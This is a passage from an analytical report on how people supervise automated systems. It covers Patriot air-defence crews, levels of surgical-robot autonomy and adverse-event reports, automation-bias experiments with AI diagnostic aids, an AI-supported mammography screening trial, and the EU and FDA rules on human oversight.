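The aviators clearly preferred to hand over dynamic tasks. Across 68 trials, they handed over resource management without a prompt in 59 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They also left the automation on for longer when they started it themselves than when they accepted a prompt.

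Neither age nor flight hours predicted how well the aviators performed. The study included only 17 aviators and no novices for comparison, so this is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. It does suggest that flight hours are a poor substitute for testing whether someone can supervise a particular automated system. Another limitation is that five-minute simulated tasks cannot reproduce the long, uneventful watches that worried the Army after 2003.

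### What "positive human control" requires

Hawley wrote in 2017 that systems such as Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a US policy requiring "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the military developed or used air-defence systems. Officials could claim to meet it by putting "a warm body" at the controls.

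By that standard, humans had control in all three of the American shootdowns of 2003 and 2024. Someone could have stopped the Patriot that hit the Tornado, someone gave the order that released the missile at the F/A-18, and the Gettysburg's commander decided to fire. Requiring human control in this sense does little to protect anyone, since all three cases met the requirement.

A stricter requirement would cover what operators can do as well as where they sit. Testers could give crews unscripted exercises with false tracks, failed transponders and lost communications, then record how many wrongful engagements the crews stopped and how many real threats they let through. Both figures matter, because a crew could stop every wrongful engagement by never firing. The exercises would also have to include long uneventful periods, since a crew that catches every error in a busy half-hour may still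 miss one at the end of a quiet night.

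## Surgical robots and diagnostic aids

Like the crew of a Patriot missile battery, surgeons who supervise a robot must know when to step in, and what they need to know depends on how much the robot does by itself. Doctors who use diagnostic aids make the final decision, but the aid may already have influenced it. In both cases, the patient bears most of the harm if the doctor misjudges the machine.

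### From copied movements to automatic cutting

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the robots into five levels of autonomy. The table's descriptions of the two highest levels come from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

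| Level | What the robot does | Example | Robots | What the surgeon must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci | 42 | Whether the instruments respond as they should |
| 2 | Carries out a preset action | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 4 | Whether the action suits this patient, and when to stop it |
| 3 | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements | 3 | Whether the plan is right and the robot is following it |
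| 4 | Carries out a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | None | 0 | Which situations the robot cannot handle |
| 5 | Operates without human involvement | None | 0 | Whether to use the robot at all |

A surgeon using the da Vinci robot makes every surgical decision, so trusting the robot mostly means trusting its mechanics. A surgeon using TSolution One must also trust a plan that software made from the patient's anatomy. Before the robot starts, the surgeon approves the plan and registers the anatomy by matching the plan to the position of the patient's bone. If the registration is wrong, the robot may carry out a good plan smoothly in the wrong place.

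The levels are open to dispute. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because a machine cuts the tissue while the surgeon only supervises. They also describe pacemakers as effectively Level 5, which would mean that doctors accepted autonomous devices long ago.

Gumbs and colleagues rightly note that machines already act on patients without a human hand guiding them, but they acknowledge that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. An eye laser follows a sequence the surgeon has set, so its past performance is a good guide to its next operation. A robot that has learned from examples may respond to unfamiliar anatomy in ways nobody has seen before. A surgeon's experience with the laser is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust the robot.

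### Autonomous surgery by late 2026

Robots that learn from examples can now complete long parts of an operation on animals or animal organs. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot perform steps of a gallbladder removal on eight organs outside the body. One program planned the tasks and gave corrections in words, and another turned these instructions into movements. The robot succeeded on all eight without human help, but a robot with a true success rate of only 69 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same.

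Living tissue bleeds and moves, which makes surgery harder. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues recorded the movements of a surgeon's hand-held instruments during appendix removals on four live rabbits. They trained a two-armed robot on 849 of these recordings, then used it to operate on four others. The robot completed three of the four operations, which included cutting tissue with an electric current.

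A surgeon supervised the robot and told it which phase of the operation came next. A program meant to recognise the phases from video failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. A surgeon could easily miss this kind of limit, because it depended on the camera and not on the difficulty of the surgery. Yee and colleagues also required five conditions before the robot could apply current, including two consecutive requests and a closed jaw on the cutting instrument.

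In 2016, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot joined sections of pig intestine under supervision, with more consistent stitches than those of human surgeons, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. *No Hands on Deck*, an article by the patent firm Mewburn Ellis, describes a later robot from Shanghai MedBot that removed a pig's gallbladder. It completed 88 per cent of the steps at the first attempt and the rest with minimal correction.

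*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* lists further tasks that robots have performed autonomously in live animals, including suturing and retinal injections. It points out that these tasks are short and few researchers have studied jobs that last a whole operation, such as keeping the camera pointed at the right place.

Surgical robots have had much less autonomy when operating on people. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, reports no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use and no human trials of surgical robots trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A cataract robot whose AI identifies tissues in the eye and guides the arms has had its first human trial. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that the robot's developers are working towards more automation.

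### What adverse-event reports show

The most comprehensive figures on harm from surgical robots come from Alemzadeh and colleagues' analysis of reports to the FDA between 2000 and 2013, which *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises. Over an estimated 1.75 million operations, the FDA received 10,624 reports, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, it received reports of about 83 injuries or deaths per 100,000 operations.

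The most common specific problem was burnt or broken instrument pieces falling into the patient, at 14.7 per cent. Unintended activation of an instrument accounted for 8.6 per cent and system or software errors for 5 per cent. These problems mostly concern whether the machine worked, because surgeons directly controlled nearly all robots of that period.

In 10.4 per cent of the reported events, staff had to restart the system, switch to non-robotic surgery or reschedule. That is about one reported interruption per 1,600 operations, so a surgeon who performed 200 a year would expect one about every eight years. The true rate is probably higher, because many problems go unreported. Even so, surgeons cannot learn how to take over just by using the robot, and need to practise in simulations.

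Reports about newer devices that use AI have caused more alarm. One such device is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the device's first three years or so. After the manufacturer added AI, it received at least 100.

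The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* describes a lawsuit that claims TruDi's AI "misled" a surgeon, who injured a patient's carotid artery and caused a stroke. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) reports another allegation in the litigation, that the manufacturer aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy. A court would have to decide whether either claim is true.

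Reports may have risen because surgeons used TruDi more often or because publicity about injuries encouraged people to report them, so the rise does not show that AI made the device more dangerous. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail and cannot by themselves establish who or what was to blame. They also rarely help researchers study trust calibration. To judge whether a surgeon overtrusted a navigation screen, investigators would need to know what else the surgeon could see and whether it should have raised doubts.

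Comparisons between robots are similarly weak when they don't account for how often each robot is used. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, found 140 reports about robots for joint replacement, including 46 about the ROSA Recon and 45 about the MAKO. If surgeons had used one of these two robots five times as often as the other, its rate of reported failures would be about one-fifth as high.

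### Taking over from a robot

As robots do more, surgeons will spend more time supervising. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, propose that a robot working inside blood vessels should suggest a plan of subtasks, wait for a doctor to approve it and then carry it out under close supervision. If the doctor is in another hospital, the robot should pause when it detects a fault, and the staff beside the patient should know how and when to intervene.

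Approval gives the doctor time to think, but a doctor who has approved a subtask may still have to stop it quickly. The robot in the rabbit experiment had a speed limit of 50 millimetres per second, so an instrument could move up to 25 millimetres in the half-second that a doctor might need to notice a mistake and react. The doctor therefore has to anticipate the robot's mistakes or rely on engineered limits.

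Taking over also requires skill at the task. Yang and colleagues hope that autonomy will help less experienced doctors perform complex procedures, such as repairing a heart valve through a catheter. Success at one such repair improves noticeably after about 50 cases and is still improving at 200. Doctors who mostly watch a robot may never get that practice. Automating the hardest subtasks first, as proposed, would make this worse, because doctors would have to take over the parts they had practised least.

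There is little evidence on whether surgeons' trust in robots is calibrated. Adverse-event reports do not show how well surgeons' expectations of a robot match its performance, or whether surgeons step in when it is about to fail. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 30 had FDA clearances without any clinical testing data, so surgeons may also lack good evidence to base their trust on.

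Research on other kinds of AI advice only partly fills the gap. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that none had formally analysed calibration. In the one study that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, participants' reliance fell less than their stated trust. The review excluded studies that dealt only with clinical workflow, so it provides little evidence about operating theatres.

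Questionnaires about trust may not predict how much people use a medical aid. In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) found that personality and similar traits predicted people's stated trust in an aid for a medical screening task, but not how much they used it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers know more about diagnostic aids because experiments can give doctors wrong advice without endangering anyone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed an AI system suggested each category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

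| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. The right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so if the 12 with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the advice caused only part of the gap in accuracy.

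A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving different doctors different advice about the same patients. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

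If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included judging its output critically. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

Another experiment suggests that an aid can mislead doctors and still help them overall. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance on average, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one.

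### Why breast screening can still improve

The strongest evidence that a diagnostic aid helps comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. AI-supported screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers without causing more false alarms, while two radiologists reading each mammogram without AI found 73.8 per cent.

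This does not contradict the experiments with planted errors, which measure what happens when the advice is wrong. The trial measures the combined effect of all the advice, right and wrong, and the rest of the screening process, so its result depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist working alone classifies 75 per cent of mammograms correctly, and responds to advice as the moderately experienced group did in the 2023 experiment. The radiologist's accuracy would fall to 64 per cent with an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, as in the main part of that experiment, and rise to 78 per cent with one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Wrong advice would be equally likely to mislead the radiologist in both cases, but any aid that was right more than about 89 per cent of the time would improve the radiologist's accuracy.

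The Swedish programme used AI to help determine how many radiologists read each mammogram, as well as to advise them. The system gave each image a risk score, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the highest-risk ones. It also marked suspicious areas. This directed radiologists' attention to the women most likely to have cancer, which can improve results even if individual radiologists sometimes follow bad advice from the system.

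The higher detection rate needs careful interpretation. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's figures imply the following for two equally large groups of women.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 74 | 95 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 26 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 118 |

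Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Finding them early may help in some cases, because the cancer would otherwise have grown until the next screening, but others might never have caused harm. The trial supports using this screening process, but it does not show whether the radiologists could tell when the AI was wrong. A programme could find out by occasionally inserting test images with misleading AI scores, as long as no real patient's result depended on them.

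### The patient's position

Patients usually cannot check either the doctor or the machine. Kim and colleagues call this epistemic dependence, and it was the reason for their timetable experiment, in which an AI assistant helped to correct a human adviser's mistakes. People mainly judged the adviser, and it made no significant difference whether the AI monitored the adviser automatically or the adviser asked it for help. Kim and colleagues had expected people to give the AI some of the credit, especially when it monitored the adviser automatically.

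Patients might react similarly to a surgeon whose robot prevents a mistake, although surgery involves much more risk than a university timetable. If they did, telling them about such corrections could make them trust a good surgeon less without making them trust the robot more. Hiding the corrections would leave patients with a false picture of both, and neither policy would ensure that their trust matched the quality of their care.

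Patients may also misunderstand how much a robot does. Surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots described in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (July 2026), as the title of UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* makes clear. The robots needed recalibrating several times, and the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. Someone who read only the ABC News headline could easily overestimate the robots' abilities and underestimate the surgeons' part in the operations.

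Patients can ask how much of an operation the robot does by itself, how often the surgeon has used it, and whether the surgeon could finish by hand. They still have to trust the answers, so they depend on hospitals and regulators to check doctors and machines.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs outside assessment. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

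The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. As of December 2026, they do not yet bind manufacturers. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, already requires instructions to describe a device's performance and remaining risks. Gumbs and colleagues object that this regulation assumes a device stays the same after approval, whereas software that learns may change.

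Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. In a study in Pakistan, doctors who had learned to judge AI output critically still scored lower when that output contained planted errors. Regulators could get better evidence by asking manufacturers to test whether typical users catch a system's mistakes.

In the US, the FDA regulates surgical robots and AI diagnostic aids under general medical device law. Labels on prescription devices must state relevant hazards and precautions. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

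The FDA treats all the surgical robots in the review by Lee and colleagues as moderate-risk devices. Manufacturers usually gain clearance by showing that a new robot is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. At Levels 2 and 3 of autonomy, the main protection is that surgeons must review and approve the robot's automated actions. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots.

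In September 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The agency also planned a two-day public workshop on evaluating robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. Draft guidance does not bind manufacturers, so surgeons' approval remains the main safeguard for now.
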